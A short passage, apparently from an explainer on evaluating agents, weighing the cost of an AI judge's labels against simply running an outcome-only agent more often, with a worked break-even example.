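The judge's cost can change whether its labels are worth adding. If grading a run costs 20% as much as the run itself, the outcome-only agent gets 1.2 times as many runs for the same money, and the break-even point in the worked example falls from 711 graded runs to about 556. In deployment, however, users supply the runs, and a developer usually can't buy more. The developer could still spend the judge's fee on something else, such as paying people to find out how more of the existing runs turned out.
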